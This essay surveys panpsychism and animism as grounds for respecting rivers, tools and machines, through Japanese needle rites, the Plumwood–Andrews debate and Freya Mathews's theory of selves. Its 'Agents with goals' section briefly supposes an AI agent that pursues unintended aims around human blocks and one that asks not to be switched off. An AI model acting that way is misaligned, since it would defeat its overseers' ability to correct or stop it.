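# Panpsychist and Animist Respect for Rivers, Tools and Machines

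## Moral standing, panpsychism and animism explained

Panpsychism is the philosophical view that mind, or at least experience, is a basic feature of all matter. Animism refers to ways of life in which people address and treat some animals, places or things as persons. Panpsychism's history is mostly in metaphysics, while animism's is in religion and anthropology. Writers on the environment, and lately on robots, draw on both when they ask whether people owe anything to rivers, stones, tools or machines. The answer depends largely on what "owe" means, which a Japanese ceremony for needles helps to clarify.

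On 8 February or 8 December each year, people in Japan who sew bring old needles to a temple or shrine and push them into a block of tofu. The tofu is meant to give a needle that has worked hard all its life an easy last task. *Mortuary Rites for Inanimate Objects* (Kretschmer, 2000) describes the custom at three temples in Tokyo. Participants said they had come to thank the needles, and they also prayed for safety while sewing and for greater skill. The needle may be owed something, so that throwing it in the bin would wrong it. Or the ceremony may concern only the people who used the needle and what sort of people they want to be.

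### Three reasons for thanking a needle

Philosophers mostly use "moral status" and "moral standing" interchangeably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines the term this way: an entity has moral status exactly when it matters morally in its own right, however little. Non-utilitarian accounts add that anyone who disregards such an entity without justification not only acts wrongly but also wrongs the entity. Utilitarians don't need that addition, because for them it is enough to count the entity's welfare. A **moral patient** is a being that people can wrong, so they have duties to it and not merely duties about it. In *Moral Circle Explosion*, Sebo (2022) illustrates the difference by comparing a person with a painting. Someone might have a duty not to destroy either, but having moral standing means mattering for one's own sake. The Cambridge chapter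 *Moral Status* says a painting lacks moral status because it has no interests. Nothing can go well or badly for a painting or a car, so no duty can hold for its sake. If the needle is a moral patient, someone who throws it away carelessly may wrong it, even if nobody finds out.

**Indirect regard** is care for a thing for the sake of people, beauty or one's own character. In the best-known example, Kant thought people should avoid cruelty to animals because it could form habits that led them to be cruel to human beings. Such reasons may be good, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but they are not reasons for the animal's sake. On this view, someone who throws away the needle wrongs at most another person, such as a grandmother who wanted to keep it or a cleaner who pricks a finger on it. The act may wrong nobody and only make the thrower a little more wasteful.

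**Relational respect** is regard that people owe a thing because of their relationship to it, through use, kinship, place or gratitude, regardless of what goes on inside the thing. Ordinary morality includes something close to this. Everyone has a reason not to kill a child because of the child's moral status, and a parent has a further reason that comes from being the parent. The idea of relational respect relies on the claim that ties can give people reasons even when a thing has no moral status. A critic can object that parenthood carries its special weight only because the child already matters. If the claim is right, a seamstress who throws out a needle after thirty years of use is ungrateful towards it, even if the needle doesn't suffer or lose anything. Whether she has also wronged the needle depends on whether anyone can wrong a thing that has no interests, which the definition doesn't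 settle.

Suppose a stranger who has never sewn finds the same needle on the pavement and drops it in a bin. If the needle is a moral patient, the stranger may wrong it just as the seamstress would. If respect rests on gratitude for use, the stranger owes the needle nothing, having never used it. If the needle deserves only indirect regard, what matters is whether anyone minds or how the habit affects the stranger. The participants' talk of gratitude fits relational respect best, while their prayers for skill and safety are for their own benefit, and one ceremony can include both.

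### Panpsychism

The needle would have a stronger claim to be a moral patient if it had experiences, and panpsychism seems to imply that it does. The word literally means that everything has a mind, but philosophers today generally mean something weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* defines it as the view that mentality is fundamental and ubiquitous in the natural world. Most of these philosophers mean experience rather than thought. A thing is usually said to have experience, or to be conscious, if there is something it is like to be that thing. Panpsychists hold that experience grows simpler from humans to horses to mice and so on, perhaps down to electrons, but they do not credit electrons with hopes or beliefs.

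Panpsychism is attractive because its rivals face problems. Physicalists, who hold that everything is physical, struggle to explain how consciousness could arise from matter that has none. Dualists, who hold that mind and matter are different kinds of thing, struggle to explain how the two interact. Both problems seem smaller if experience is already part of matter.

Panpsychists disagree about which things have basic experience. Micropsychists think the smallest things do. On the most common version, a person's consciousness consists in the experiences of particles in the brain, suitably arranged, much as a party consists in people dancing and drinking. The standard objection is the "combination problem" of explaining how tiny experiences could add up to a single large one. Emergentists avoid some forms of this problem by holding that the particles' experiences *cause* a new mind, which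 exists alongside them or replaces them. But a new basic mind ought to have new causal powers, and the philosopher David Papineau has argued that neuroscientists have found no sign of any.

Cosmopsychists hold that the universe as a whole is conscious. Freya Mathews's "living-cosmos panpsychism" is one version, in which individual things are local forms of one universal subject. Panprotopsychists say only that matter has properties that are not experiences but yield experience in the right combinations. The environmental philosopher Val Plumwood left consciousness out of her "weak panpsychism" and argued that mindlike qualities, such as goal-directedness, are widespread in nature.

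A panpsychist need not think that a rock or a table is a subject of experience. Everyone in a football crowd has a mind, but it does not follow that the crowd has one. Leibniz distinguished true unities from mere aggregates, and Alfred North Whitehead, the leading panpsychist of the twentieth century, adopted a version of this distinction. Whitehead thought that the elementary activities in lifeless matter thwart one another and average out to almost nothing, whereas a living body coordinates them.

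Panpsychists need a further theory to say which larger things have experiences of their own, and Roelofs and Kuske (2024), in *If Panpsychism Is True, Then What?*, found that panpsychists disagree about the answer. Universalists accept every object, including a steel needle, and every collection of objects, usually because they see no non-arbitrary way to decide which things are unified enough to count. Biopsychists accept only living organisms, apart from whatever is fundamental, so they exclude the needle. Others borrow from integrated information theory, a scientific theory that locates consciousness wherever the integration of information in a system reaches a local peak. On that approach, a plant is probably a society of conscious cells rather than a conscious individual.

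Moving from experience to moral status requires another premise. "Broad sentientism" holds that any capacity for consciousness is enough for moral status, while "narrow sentientism" requires consciousness that feels good or bad. Roelofs and Kuske show that universalism and broad sentientism together imply that everything has moral status. Universalism and narrow sentientism imply this only if good and bad feelings are as widespread as consciousness. Without universalism, the most radical result is that fundamental particles have moral status but the needle itself does not.

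Gottlieb and Fischer (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Panpsychism*, are prepared to grant moral standing to electrons. Panpsychists want the facts about human pain to follow from the facts about particles, and it is hard to see how they could if nothing in a particle's experience were good or bad for it. Roelofs and Kuske are less convinced, because pain might arise from an arrangement of elements that are not themselves painful. Electrons' behaviour doesn't settle the question, since two electrons moving apart could be either enjoying the distance or escaping an unpleasant closeness. Gottlieb and Fischer conclude that because nobody knows what is good or bad for an electron, its moral standing gives people no clear reason to act differently.

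Larger objects raise a similar difficulty. Roelofs and Kuske cite the philosopher Simon P. James's example of a chipped china vase. Calling the chip "damage" may reflect only what people want from vases, since from a detached point of view the vase may simply have passed from one state into another. Likewise, a blunt needle is no longer any good for sewing, but it is unclear why that should be bad for the needle or why soft tofu should be a kindness to it. A universalist can therefore hold that the needle is a subject the seamstress could wrong, yet still be unable to tell her what would wrong it.

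### Animism, the new animism and Shinto

The English anthropologist Edward Burnett Tylor gave animism its classic definition in 1871. In *Primitive Culture* he applied the little-used word to "the deep-lying doctrine of Spiritual Beings". He held that all religions grew from this belief (*Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*), and in a much-quoted passage he wrote of spirits inhabiting trees, rocks and waterfalls. Later scholars objected to the theory behind this definition. According to *The Animation of Nature and the Nature of Animation* (2025), Tylor's animism belongs to a theory of human progress that treats seeing life in lifeless objects as an error of the "primitive" mind, and it groups very different practices from all over the world under one heading. Critics have also objected to the word "belief". People who honour things often care more about performing a rite correctly than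 about any doctrine, and Japanese has an expression for half believing and half doubting. Gygi (2018), in *Things that Believe*, reports that memorial rites for dolls give their owners a sense of closure through correct practice, without addressing what anyone believes about the dolls.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animism*, anthropologists of the "new animism" study how Indigenous communities carry on social relations with non-human beings. Swancutt (2019), in *Animism*, calls animism a sensibility and a way of relating that can extend to cars, robots and computers, though she still counts the attribution of sentience as part of it. Irving Hallowell's work with the Ojibwe and Graham Harvey's later writing made "person" the central term. Mathews, in *Living Cosmos Panpsychism*, finds the approach appealing as a guide to conduct but thinks it leaves philosophical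 questions unanswered, such as which things count as alive. A hill or a stream is often just part of a larger landform, with no clear identity of its own, and new animists say little about what entitles it to respect. They could reply that the relation itself is the basis for respect, but anyone who claims that the hill is a moral patient would need a further argument.

Shinto is the Japanese tradition of worshipping kami, beings or powers that people usually associate with a particular place, object or ancestor. *The Animation of Nature and the Nature of Animation* argues that this worship is always particular and local, although general accounts often say that kami dwell in trees, rivers and rocks everywhere. It retells a story from an eighth-century gazetteer of Hitachi Province, in which a man named Matachi was clearing reed plains for rice when a crowd of horned snakes came to keep people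 out of the fields. He drove them off with a spear, then set a stick in the ground at the foot of the mountain. The land above the stick would belong to the kami and the land below it to the people. Matachi promised to become their priest and worship them for ever, and begged them not to strike or bear a grudge. These kami clearly have minds, since they can bear grudges. But Matachi's worship rests on a settlement with the powers of one hillside, and he owes them reverence and a boundary that people respect. Shinto does not account for all Japanese regard for things. Most memorial services for objects are Buddhist, according to Kretschmer, although some shrines hold them too.

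### A theory of all matter and a practice about some things

Reference works sometimes describe animism as if it were panpsychism with more developed minds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on panpsychism, for example, describes animism, as commonly understood, as the view that all things possess a fully developed, intelligent spirit. This is close to Tylor's phrase about the animation of all nature, but it fits Matachi poorly, since he made terms with the snakes on one mountain. In *Animism: Its Scope and Limits*, Graham Oppy asks whether a panpsychist must also be an animist. He leaves the question open because the answer depends on how much weight life, movement and action should have beside experience. He also asks what would explain why one particular rock is animate. Someone who believes that a spirit has attached itself to the rock can point to the spirit, but a panpsychist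 has no such answer, because the rock consists of the same kinds of particles as the needle, the tofu and the rubbish bin.

Animist practice, by contrast, singles out particular things, and traditions differ over which ones. Mathews observes that in many animist cultures rocks may count as inspirited while tables and cars do not. In Japan, however, every object that Kretschmer knew to have received a memorial service was man-made, and services for plants were extremely rare, even though plants have the better claim to sentience. Kretschmer's explanation is the human effort invested in the object, which is a fact about people's dealings with it. If that is right, proving or refuting panpsychism would not show whether people in Tokyo who sew are right to thank their needles.

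Cases as unlike as these are easier to compare with the same four questions put to each:

- What does the regard rest on: an inner life, a relationship, or some benefit to people?
- Whom can people wrong by withholding it, the thing itself or only one another?
- What do they owe, which might be anything from a word of thanks to leaving a mountainside alone?
- Does the regard take in things that people have made?

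Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Matachi's settlement covers a mountainside and the creatures on it, while the seamstress thanks a needle, a manufactured tool. Both act from a relationship, but Matachi could wrong beings able to resent it, and it is doubtful that the seamstress could wrong a needle.

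## Val Plumwood, John Andrews and the objection about machines

A needle has no feelings, so it was hard to see how the seamstress could wrong it. The Australian philosopher Val Plumwood thought that even things without feelings could have a claim on people, if they were directed toward some end that people could obstruct. She was thinking of rivers, mountains and forests. In 1998 John Andrews, a philosopher at the University of Reading, objected in the journal *Environmental Values* that her reasoning also applied to computers and tractors. Plumwood replied in the same issue.

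### From unicorns to mountains

Plumwood (1993), in *Feminism and the Mastery of Nature*, traced the modern picture of nature as dead matter largely to Descartes, who made consciousness the mark of mind and left everything else without purposes of its own. She answered that mind has several marks, including sentience, imagination, reason, goal-directedness and intentionality. Consciousness is the worst one to start from when looking for mind outside humanity, because human beings show it most strongly. She started from **intentionality**, the property of being about or directed at something else. That thing need not exist, since someone can look for a unicorn. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in the nineteenth century, thought that it set the mental apart from the physical.

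Plumwood next relies on other people's failure to confine intentionality to minds. In papers published between 1952 and 1967, Roderick Chisholm tried to define it so that it would cover everything mental and nothing else. By Plumwood's account, every version failed because it also covered statements about causes, functions and goals. C. B. Martin and Karl Pfeifer then argued in 1986 that several accepted marks of intentionality also belong to ordinary causal dispositions. Salt, for instance, is disposed to dissolve in water, so in a sense it points towards an event that may never happen. Martin and Pfeifer took this as a sign that the accounts of intentionality were faulty, since they led towards panpsychism. Plumwood instead kept intentionality as a mark of mind and gave up the sharp break between mind and nature.

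Plumwood treated directedness as the mark of mindlike qualities, and so found them in many places. She argued that every living creature has an overall life-goal that its parts serve. A tree has a good of its own and responds to its conditions in ways that she was willing to call choice. The words "growth" and "flourishing" already imply a goal, though neither implies consciousness. Nobody can understand how the parts of a forest fit together without asking what keeps the forest stable, and even a mountain is a stage in a long process with a history, a direction and a potential for change. This reasoning led her to **weak panpsychism**. She rejected strong panpsychism, the view that consciousness is fully present everywhere, which she thought would follow only if mind had to be either wholly present or wholly absent.

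How people should treat a thing depends on whether they can divert it from its course. A glaciated valley is part of the earth's long development, so someone who dams it may hinder what Plumwood called its journey. A Coca-Cola bottle has no journey to help or hinder. If people think of it as an artefact, it comes under the ethics of how humans treat one another and is owed only indirect regard. The valley, however, raises the same difficulty as the chipped vase. If a landslide blocked it instead of a dam, Plumwood would presumably count the landslide as part of the valley's story, yet the valley would fill with water either way. If only the dam is a hindrance, the reason seems to be who built it rather than anything the valley has lost.

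In this argument she remarked that even the machine is less "dead" than the mechanistic world-view suggests. She also warned against replacing the split between reason and nature with one between the organic and the mechanical, which would give living things moral status by excluding machines.

### Computers, tractors and an android

Andrews (1998), in *Weak Panpsychism and Environmental Ethics*, read that remark as welcoming machines into moral consideration. Other philosophers who based moral status on goal-directedness had found machines embarrassing and tried to word the criterion to exclude them. Otherwise, environmentalists would apparently have to protect the technology they blamed for ruining the environment. To Andrews, Plumwood seemed happy to accept this result because she was hostile to moral boundaries of any kind. But her own criterion draws a boundary, since it excludes bottles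 and cupboards even if it includes computers and tractors. Andrews pointed out that excluding a class of things is wrong only if those things ought to be included.

He then appealed to the intuition that nobody doubts morality requires saving a person over a machine, however sophisticated. People may be sorry to lose the machine, but for its beauty or usefulness, much as they would be sorry about a slashed Picasso. Andrews thought this intuition so strong that a proof of intentionality in machines ought to make philosophers drop intentionality as a criterion for moral consideration rather than extend that consideration to machines. He added that people who debate whether computers have minds rarely ask how the answer would affect the way we should treat computers, and that even ardent believers in artificial intelligence had not seriously called for the liberation of computers.

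Andrews used an example from one of the *Aliens* films, in which a monster tears a pilot in half. Viewers are horrified until they see wires instead of blood and tissue. The pilot is an android that does not suffer and is indifferent to the damage, so viewers lose their moral interest in it. Yet on a functionalist theory, which defines mental states by what they do, the android has sophisticated intentional capacities. Andrews concluded that such capacities are not enough for moral consideration and that a being must be able to care about what happens to it.

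The film scene cannot establish this alone, because the android differs from a human victim in several ways: it consists of wires, feels no pain and doesn't mind. In Andrews's other example, Frankenstein's monster arouses sympathy because readers believe that he really cares about his plight, which suggests that being made does not by itself rule out moral status. Andrews also doubted that moral status requires intentionality. A raw pain is arguably not about anything, but it still matters because of how it feels.

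Andrews's objection about redescription applies more strongly to mountains than to machines. Everyone already knew that long causal processes shape mountains, and calling those processes "intentional" adds no new fact. People still differ from mountains in that they choose, hope and imagine. Andrews compared this relabelling with telling a strict follower of Descartes, who regards chickens as automata, that chickens deserve consideration because automatism is a kind of soul activity. Plumwood's defenders can reply that the new word draws attention to a real likeness between people and mountains, but they then have to explain why this likeness matters morally. The logical failures of Chisholm and others don't help with that.

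### Whether people are fit for the relationship

In *Intentional Recognition and Reductive Rationality*, Plumwood (1998) replied that Andrews had attacked a theory she did not hold. He assumed she was looking for a property that would qualify beings for moral consideration. She denied that any single property could do this, even among humans, and thought intentionality was an especially poor candidate. A person who adds another layer of thought about how to deceive somebody has a more complex mind, but does not deserve more respect for it.

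Plumwood proposed the **intentional recognition stance**, a readiness to meet other beings as possible sources of purposes, needs and communication. She wrote that the question was less whether other beings are good enough for ethically rich relationships than "whether WE are", because expectations affect what people are able to notice. In the history of racism and sexism, many observers expected to find no mind worth attending to and found none. Someone who has learned to see a forest as a mechanism will likewise miss whatever needs it has, even when the evidence is good. On this view, a finding about who has a mind can't be trusted unless the observer was open to other minds from the start.

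Her denial does not fit her 1993 book perfectly. In an endnote, Plumwood wrote that respect could potentially apply wherever people can discern an autonomous intentional system. She also suggested extending moral consideration at least to beings with an end, or "telos", of their own. That is close to a qualifying test, so Andrews had some grounds for his reading. But by writing "at least", she left open whether other beings also qualify, and she did not say in the note that beings with more intentionality deserve more consideration.

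Plumwood and Andrews also disagreed about ranking. Plumwood had hoped that beings with different kinds of intentionality would not fall on a single scale. Andrews replied that one can count a being's capacities or compare their complexity. An acorn can only become an oak, for example, whereas a person can have several goals and settle conflicts between them. He concluded that weak panpsychism is compatible with a hierarchy that puts humans at the top. In response, Plumwood invited readers to try ranking themselves against a mountain. She accepted that comparisons like Andrews's are possible but denied that they measure worth.

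She called her alternative **non-ranking**. She wanted people to avoid placing beings on a single scale wherever they could, and giving every being equal weight still does that. Doctors in an emergency sometimes have to decide whom to treat first, but a humane health system keeps such decisions to a minimum and makes them case by case, without keeping a list of inferior patients. She thought people should treat conflicts with other species in the same way, and she denied that every human always outweighs every non-human. She also pointed to cultures that picture nature as an exchange of gifts, in which everyone benefits and in turn becomes food for others. People in these cultures can eat other beings without claiming to be superior to them.

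### Whose purposes a machine carries

Plumwood said that Andrews had missed the pages where she discussed machines. Aristotle held that the purpose of a bed belongs to its maker, not to the bed. In a 1993 endnote, Plumwood had already applied this idea to machines, whose ends are external to them, and contrasted them with things that have ends of their own. One can avoid a dualism of organic and mechanical, which treats the two as wholly alien to each other, and still accept that they differ. Ploughing therefore gives a tractor no claim to moral consideration, because it is the aim of the people who designed and drive the tractor. The machine objection fails against the position Plumwood had published.

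She valued the distinction because people need to know where to direct their gratitude or anger when a machine helps or infuriates them. This suggests that the seamstress would more sensibly thank the needle-maker than the needle. Someone with a purely relational view could answer that thirty years of shared work tie her to the needle itself, whoever made it. Plumwood's account of purposes doesn't allow for that answer, though her broader discussion of relationship might.

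Plumwood still found Aristotle's division too simple. A cherry tree in a garden has its own tendency to grow and flourish, but it also carries the gardener's aim of getting fruit or blossom. A bioengineered organism also mixes the two, as may a human being with engineered parts. Machines may develop "runaway" characteristics that their makers never intended and that may conflict with the makers' purposes. In an endnote, she suggested that a purely passive tool might be as much a limiting case as purely untouched nature. Technology can take on agencies and designs beyond those of its users, and it may then be unsafe to treat it as having no influence on what happens. She shared the theorist Donna Haraway's view that people shouldn't fear their kinship with machines. Her answer to Andrews was thus fairly clear for the ordinary machines of 1998, but she left the question open for other machines.

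### "As if" and the later animism

Andrews did not want to see mountains quarried either. He offered an aesthetic reading of weak panpsychism. Some qualities of a work of art, such as a marvellous blueness, are simply there to see or hear, while others, such as irony or sincerity, depend on taking the work as somebody's project. People can look at nature in both ways. They enjoy the colour of autumn leaves, and they also view a mountain *as if* it were Nature's project, so that it seems to brood, play tricks or offer consolation. Andrews thought this appreciation genuine so long as nobody took it literally. His other reasons for protecting a mountain included losses to present and future people and harm to conscious animals. He also agreed with the philosopher Thomas Hill that some destruction falls short of ideals of human excellence, and he thought people let themselves down when they destroy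 a mountain for stone to build motorways. Apart from the harm to animals, these are all forms of indirect regard.

Plumwood found the aesthetic picture badly suited to an ecological crisis, because people can do without an ornament but depend on living nature roughly as a nursing child depends on its mother. She also denied that all talk of purposes in nature is projection. A "brooding" mountain may become a "beckoning" one overnight because the observer has cheered up, but whether a mountain is preparing to erupt does not depend on the observer's mood. This shows that the statement "the mountain is preparing to erupt" describes the mountain, but not that "preparing" describes anything beyond rising pressure, so it does not answer Andrews's complaint about redescription.

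Her larger target was Daniel Dennett, the philosopher of mind who recommended treating many things as if they had beliefs and goals because this helps to predict what they do. Plumwood welcomed the wider recognition but thought the "as if" undid it, since it let people use the language of purpose for prediction and control without any ethical consequences. She complained that Dennett gave no independent way to tell real intentionality from the "as if" kind, apart from asking whether the subject was human. People readily see somebody in a five-day-old baby but refuse to see anybody in an adult pig. She argued that the difference lies at least partly in a choice about how to relate to them, and that people adopt a stance rather than prove it.

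In her last essay, *Nature in the Active Voice*, Plumwood went further, calling herself a "Philosophical Animist" and describing Dennett's approach as "doublethink". Her **philosophical animism** was an "enriched materialism", in which matter itself has the creative and mindlike powers that others assign to a separate designer. Evolution could then count as a kind of trial-and-error learning. She did not mean that spirits live inside trees and drive them, an idea she thought colonial writers had read into Indigenous cultures because their own tradition split mind from matter. She also defended a film about emperor penguins against critics who objected to the claim that the birds love each other. She argued that willingness to suffer for the loved one is a normal sign of love, and that although penguins may change partners the next season, most human loves do not last forever either.

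The anthropologist Deborah Bird Rose was Plumwood's friend and worked with her. In *Val Plumwood's Philosophical Animism*, Rose (2013) described this animism as a stance that opens people to other beings, not a set of truth claims about the world, and reported that Plumwood was open even to kinship with stones. This description fits Plumwood's earlier talk of openness better than her last essay, where she says that active and mindful matter surrounds us. She seems to need that claim, because without it her stance would be hard to distinguish from the "as if" that she condemned.

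### What the intuitions prove

Andrews appealed to intuition about both machines and mountains, but the appeal is stronger for machines. He and Plumwood were closer on machines than he realised, because she too thought that an ordinary machine's purposes belong to somebody else. On mountains, he assumed something that she denied. He noted that most philosophers of mind would reject their own theory if it implied that mountains have mental states, and he took this as a warning against weak panpsychism. Plumwood replied that she would not say mountains "have minds", only that they express elements of mind, and she did not share the intuition that this was absurd. Andrews conceded in a note that the argument reaches an impasse here, since each side can test the other's claim only against the intuitions in dispute.

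The intuition that we would rescue a person before a machine shows that the machine counts for less than the person, but not, as Andrews wanted, that it counts for nothing. People would also save a stranger before an oak tree or, in most cases, a dog, and few would infer that a dog has no moral status.

Davion (2002), in *Anthropocentrism, Artificial Intelligence, and Moral Network Theory*, used Plumwood's work to explain a mistake in early AI research. Researchers took it as obvious that intelligence was abstract reasoning, the thing humans supposedly do best, and assumed that sight and movement would be easy to model. But programs that could solve abstract formal problems could not work out how to get a cat out from under a bed. Davion argued that what seemed obvious came from a long tradition of placing reason above nature, and that such intuitions need political analysis. Her example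 is a good reason to examine Andrews's intuition before relying on it, but it is not evidence that the intuition is false. Plumwood's feeling for mountains also has a history, so the same caution applies to it.

The consensus that Andrews described has also weakened. *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines* places some current and foreseeable machines at roughly the same moral level as plants and trees, and caps obligations to machines at those owed to plants and trees. Sebo argues for extending at least some moral consideration to some AI systems, partly because people should be open to the possibility that these systems might have moral standing. Gellers and Holy-Luczaj (2026), in *Consider the xenobot*, take up intelligent machines as a question for environmental ethics. Andrews could no longer cite the silence of people who think about machine minds, but his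 point about caring does not depend on it and remains the strongest part of his paper.

### A river and a turbine

Openness is easiest to recommend when nothing has to be sacrificed. Suppose that in a dry summer a dam can either keep its turbines running or release enough water to keep the river below flowing. Plumwood's distinction between a thing's own purposes and its maker's helps here. The turbines have no purposes of their own, but people want the electricity they generate. The choice is therefore between the river and those people, and nobody has to weigh the turbines' interests.

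Non-ranking then rules out the assumption that those people must win because they are human. Under this principle, they should also ask whether they could avoid the conflict by using less power. Plumwood made a similar criticism of nuclear energy in her last essay, arguing that its advocates looked for a new supply when they should have questioned the demand. Questioning demand may be the most useful suggestion in many real disputes about water.

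Sometimes, however, the demand is a hospital's, and the choice remains. Plumwood's comparison with emergency medicine is less helpful here than it first appears, because doctors can ask who is in most danger and who is likely to recover, but she names no similar considerations for rivers. Openness may reveal what the river stands to lose, but not how much that loss should count. Andrews has a firmer rule, that aesthetic reasons never outweigh vital human interests, but he admits that much depends on what "vital" means and does not define it. If the machine did have purposes of its own, Plumwood's position would be even harder to apply, because people would have to be open to both the river and the machine, with no guidance on how to divide the water.

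### Agents with goals

A present-day AI agent makes that last possibility less remote than a tractor did. Someone gives it a task, and it works out the steps, uses software tools and changes its plan when blocked. If directedness were enough for moral consideration, such a system would qualify more easily than a mountain. Anyone who sees a direction in a valley's slow history can hardly deny that an agent has one. Plumwood's case for treating the agent differently from the valley therefore has to depend on whose purposes the agent pursues.

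An AI system usually serves the purposes of its user or of the company that built it. Mühlhoff (2025), in *Power Aware Ethics of AI Manifesto*, warns against describing AI systems as autonomous agents or potential moral patients, and against locating their intelligence inside the machine. He wants the focus to be on the economic interests entangled with these systems. Plumwood's advice about gratitude and anger likewise implies that someone harmed by an agent that did what its developers intended should be angry with the developers.

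Her "runaway" machines are harder to classify. Developers train an agent rather than writing its tendencies line by line, and training can produce tendencies that nobody intended. That alone doesn't give the system an end of its own, since a tractor with faulty steering also veers in ways its makers never intended, without aiming to. A stronger candidate would be an agent that kept pursuing an unintended result and found new routes to it when people blocked the old ones. By the standard of Plumwood's 1993 endnote, this might be a telos belonging to the machine, and some moral consideration could follow. Her stance would not require anyone to trust the machine. She wrote that the company of other beings may be fearful as well as enticing, and if a machine has aims nobody gave it, that is a good reason to watch it closely.

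Andrews would ask whether the agent cares what happens to it. The film android he discussed was indifferent to its injuries, which made the question easy to answer. An AI system that asks people not to switch it off is a harder case, and Andrews had already noted John Searle's view that an android could only simulate caring. Plumwood would ask why we should suspect simulation in a machine and not in a person. If the machine was trained on human writing, there is a reason that doesn't depend on its being non-human. It has learned from many sentences in which people plead for their lives, so it could produce one whether or not it cared. A pig's squeal has no such alternative explanation, so Plumwood's argument against "as if" is stronger for the pig.

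## Freya Mathews on selves, matter and letting made things grow old

Andrews complained that Plumwood had found no mind in mountains and had only renamed familiar processes. The Australian philosopher Freya Mathews has a similar doubt about Gregory Bateson, who located mind wherever living systems respond to information, from single cells to the biosphere. In *Law in the living cosmos*, Mathews (2021) asks whether Bateson discovered mind in nature or merely redefined what biologists had already described. She also worries that if mind stops at living things, people will feel free to keep blasting landscapes where no living system is in the way. She therefore defends a stronger panpsychism, in which all matter has an inner, felt side. She recommends loyalty to cars and computers, even though a car fails her own test for whether a thing matters to itself.

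### One subject and its parts

Mathews began by asking why the universe holds together, whereas most contemporary panpsychists want to explain where consciousness came from. Space is a single unbroken field and physical laws keep things in place within it, but she argues that physics cannot explain why those laws hold or why everything does not fall apart.

Mathews looks for the answer in the structure of experience. A person can pick out an itch or a moment of elation, but neither could exist apart from the rest of that person's experience. She traces this to meaning, in the everyday sense of things mattering to somebody. Meanings run into one another and nobody can separate them without destroying them, so a mind, which is made of meanings, is indivisible too. If the physical universe has a mental inner side, it must share that indivisible structure, and this is why space holds together.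 Things can matter only to a being with an interest in its own existence, so a universe with meaning in it must be such a being, which she calls a "Self". She calls its drive to realise and increase its own existence **conativity**, Spinoza's *conatus*.

The argument is weakest where it moves from mind to space. Experience is unified in the sense that one subject has all of it, and it isn't obvious why that kind of unity should produce a space without gaps. The argument also assumes that the universe has a single inner side, whereas a panpsychist who thinks every particle has its own experience would start from a vast number of them.

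On this account the universe also divides itself into finite things, like ripples and folds in a fabric. An observer among these things sees them as the objects that physics describes, but from within they are impulses in one field of feeling. Mathews argues that the universe divides itself because nothing exists outside it, so it can have exchanges only with its own parts. Starting from one large mind avoids the puzzle of how tiny experiences combine. But as Mathews conceded in a 2017 chapter on panpsychism, it raises the reverse puzzle of how separate subjects can form inside a universal one. Her answer depends on how some of the parts are organised.

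### What makes something a self

Mathews defines a **self** as any entity, human or not, organised as a system whose own efforts keep it in existence. A wombat, for example, eats, heals and runs from dingoes, and so preserves the body that does these things. Its interest in surviving is part of what makes it a wombat. Mathews notes that one could also define selves through the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, developed by the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. She counts organisms as selves and says that ecosystems and biospheres may be selves too, but she excludes atoms and molecules.

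Mathews, like many other environmental philosophers, holds that only a being that matters to itself can have moral significance in its own right. Selfhood therefore matters morally, because on this premise all selves, and only selves, are moral patients.

Mathews argues that people owe other selves accommodation. She illustrates this with bettongs, small Australian marsupials whose digging for truffles and tubers aerates the soil of the woodland that feeds them. In her account, each side wants something that also serves the other, so both get what they need. Mathews treats this pattern as the "Law" of the cosmos and compares it with Aboriginal accounts of Law as present in the land. Selves can break this Law because they have preferences of their own, but doing so may destroy the system they live on. She admits that a predator hardly accommodates the animal it eats, and finds accommodation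 between them only at the level of populations.

Natural selection has also produced many successful parasites, so the example of the bettongs doesn't by itself show which of nature's strategies people ought to copy. To conclude that people should follow the bettongs, Mathews needs her earlier claim that the cosmos has purposes and that its parts exist to further them.

A river is harder to classify than a bettong. The fish and reeds in it are selves. Its ecosystem may be one too, if something in it counts as the system's own effort, beyond the efforts of its organisms. The water and the channel are not selves, since a river that runs dry does nothing to refill itself. Someone who poisons the river therefore wrongs the fish and perhaps the ecosystem.

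Mathews does not regard a stone as a self. In *Minding (about) Matter*, a review essay on two of Mathews's books, Rigby compares an oddly marked stone with a neighbour's dog. The dog barks because it wants the passer-by off its territory. The stone has no message of its own, but on Mathews's view a receptive person might find in it a message from the world as a whole.

By the definition, a car has no more interest in its own survival than a stone has. The car's structure is more complicated and its parts work together, but it depends on its owner to buy the fuel and a mechanic to replace the brakes.

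### Rocks, hills and cars

This definition changes how we can read Mathews's questions to the new animists about rocks, cars and hills. A hill's identity is "nominal", or a matter of naming, because people decide where it stops and the plain begins, whereas a wombat maintains its own boundary by growing and repairing its skin. In 2017 Mathews also asked, more generally, whether all human artefacts are alive.

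In Mathews's own theory, the rock, the table, the car and the hill are all parts of the one universal Self, and none is a self in its own right. Her metaphysics therefore gives no basis for the distinction many animists draw between rocks and cars, though a people's dealings with particular rocks may still provide one.

Plumwood could say that a mountain has a direction of its own, which a quarry would obstruct. Mathews treats the hill and the car alike, so she has to explain why people should respect a mountain that is not itself a self. She accepts that any explanation that works for the mountain is likely to work for a car park too.

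### Letting the world grow old

In *Reinhabiting Reality* (2005), which has a chapter called "Letting the World Grow Old", Mathews turned from what the universe is to how people should live in it. She thinks modern societies habitually replace whatever exists with their latest idea of something better. Environmentalists share this habit when they want to tear down an industrial estate and restore the wood that once stood there. In *Beyond a Materialist Environmentalism*, Mathews (2005) objects that even an ecological design is something people impose on the world. A panpsychist culture would not sharply divide natural things from artificial ones, and would accept apartment blocks and factories as part of reality along with rocks and forests.

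Mathews does not want people to preserve everything unchanged. Oppermann (2008), in *Review of Reinhabiting Reality*, quotes her description of how things age and decompose when people let them be, and how new forms then arise from them. Rigby explains that for Mathews, a return to nature means allowing a process to begin again, not recovering lost things. People might thus keep using and repairing a warehouse while swallows nest in the roof and moss spreads over the walls.

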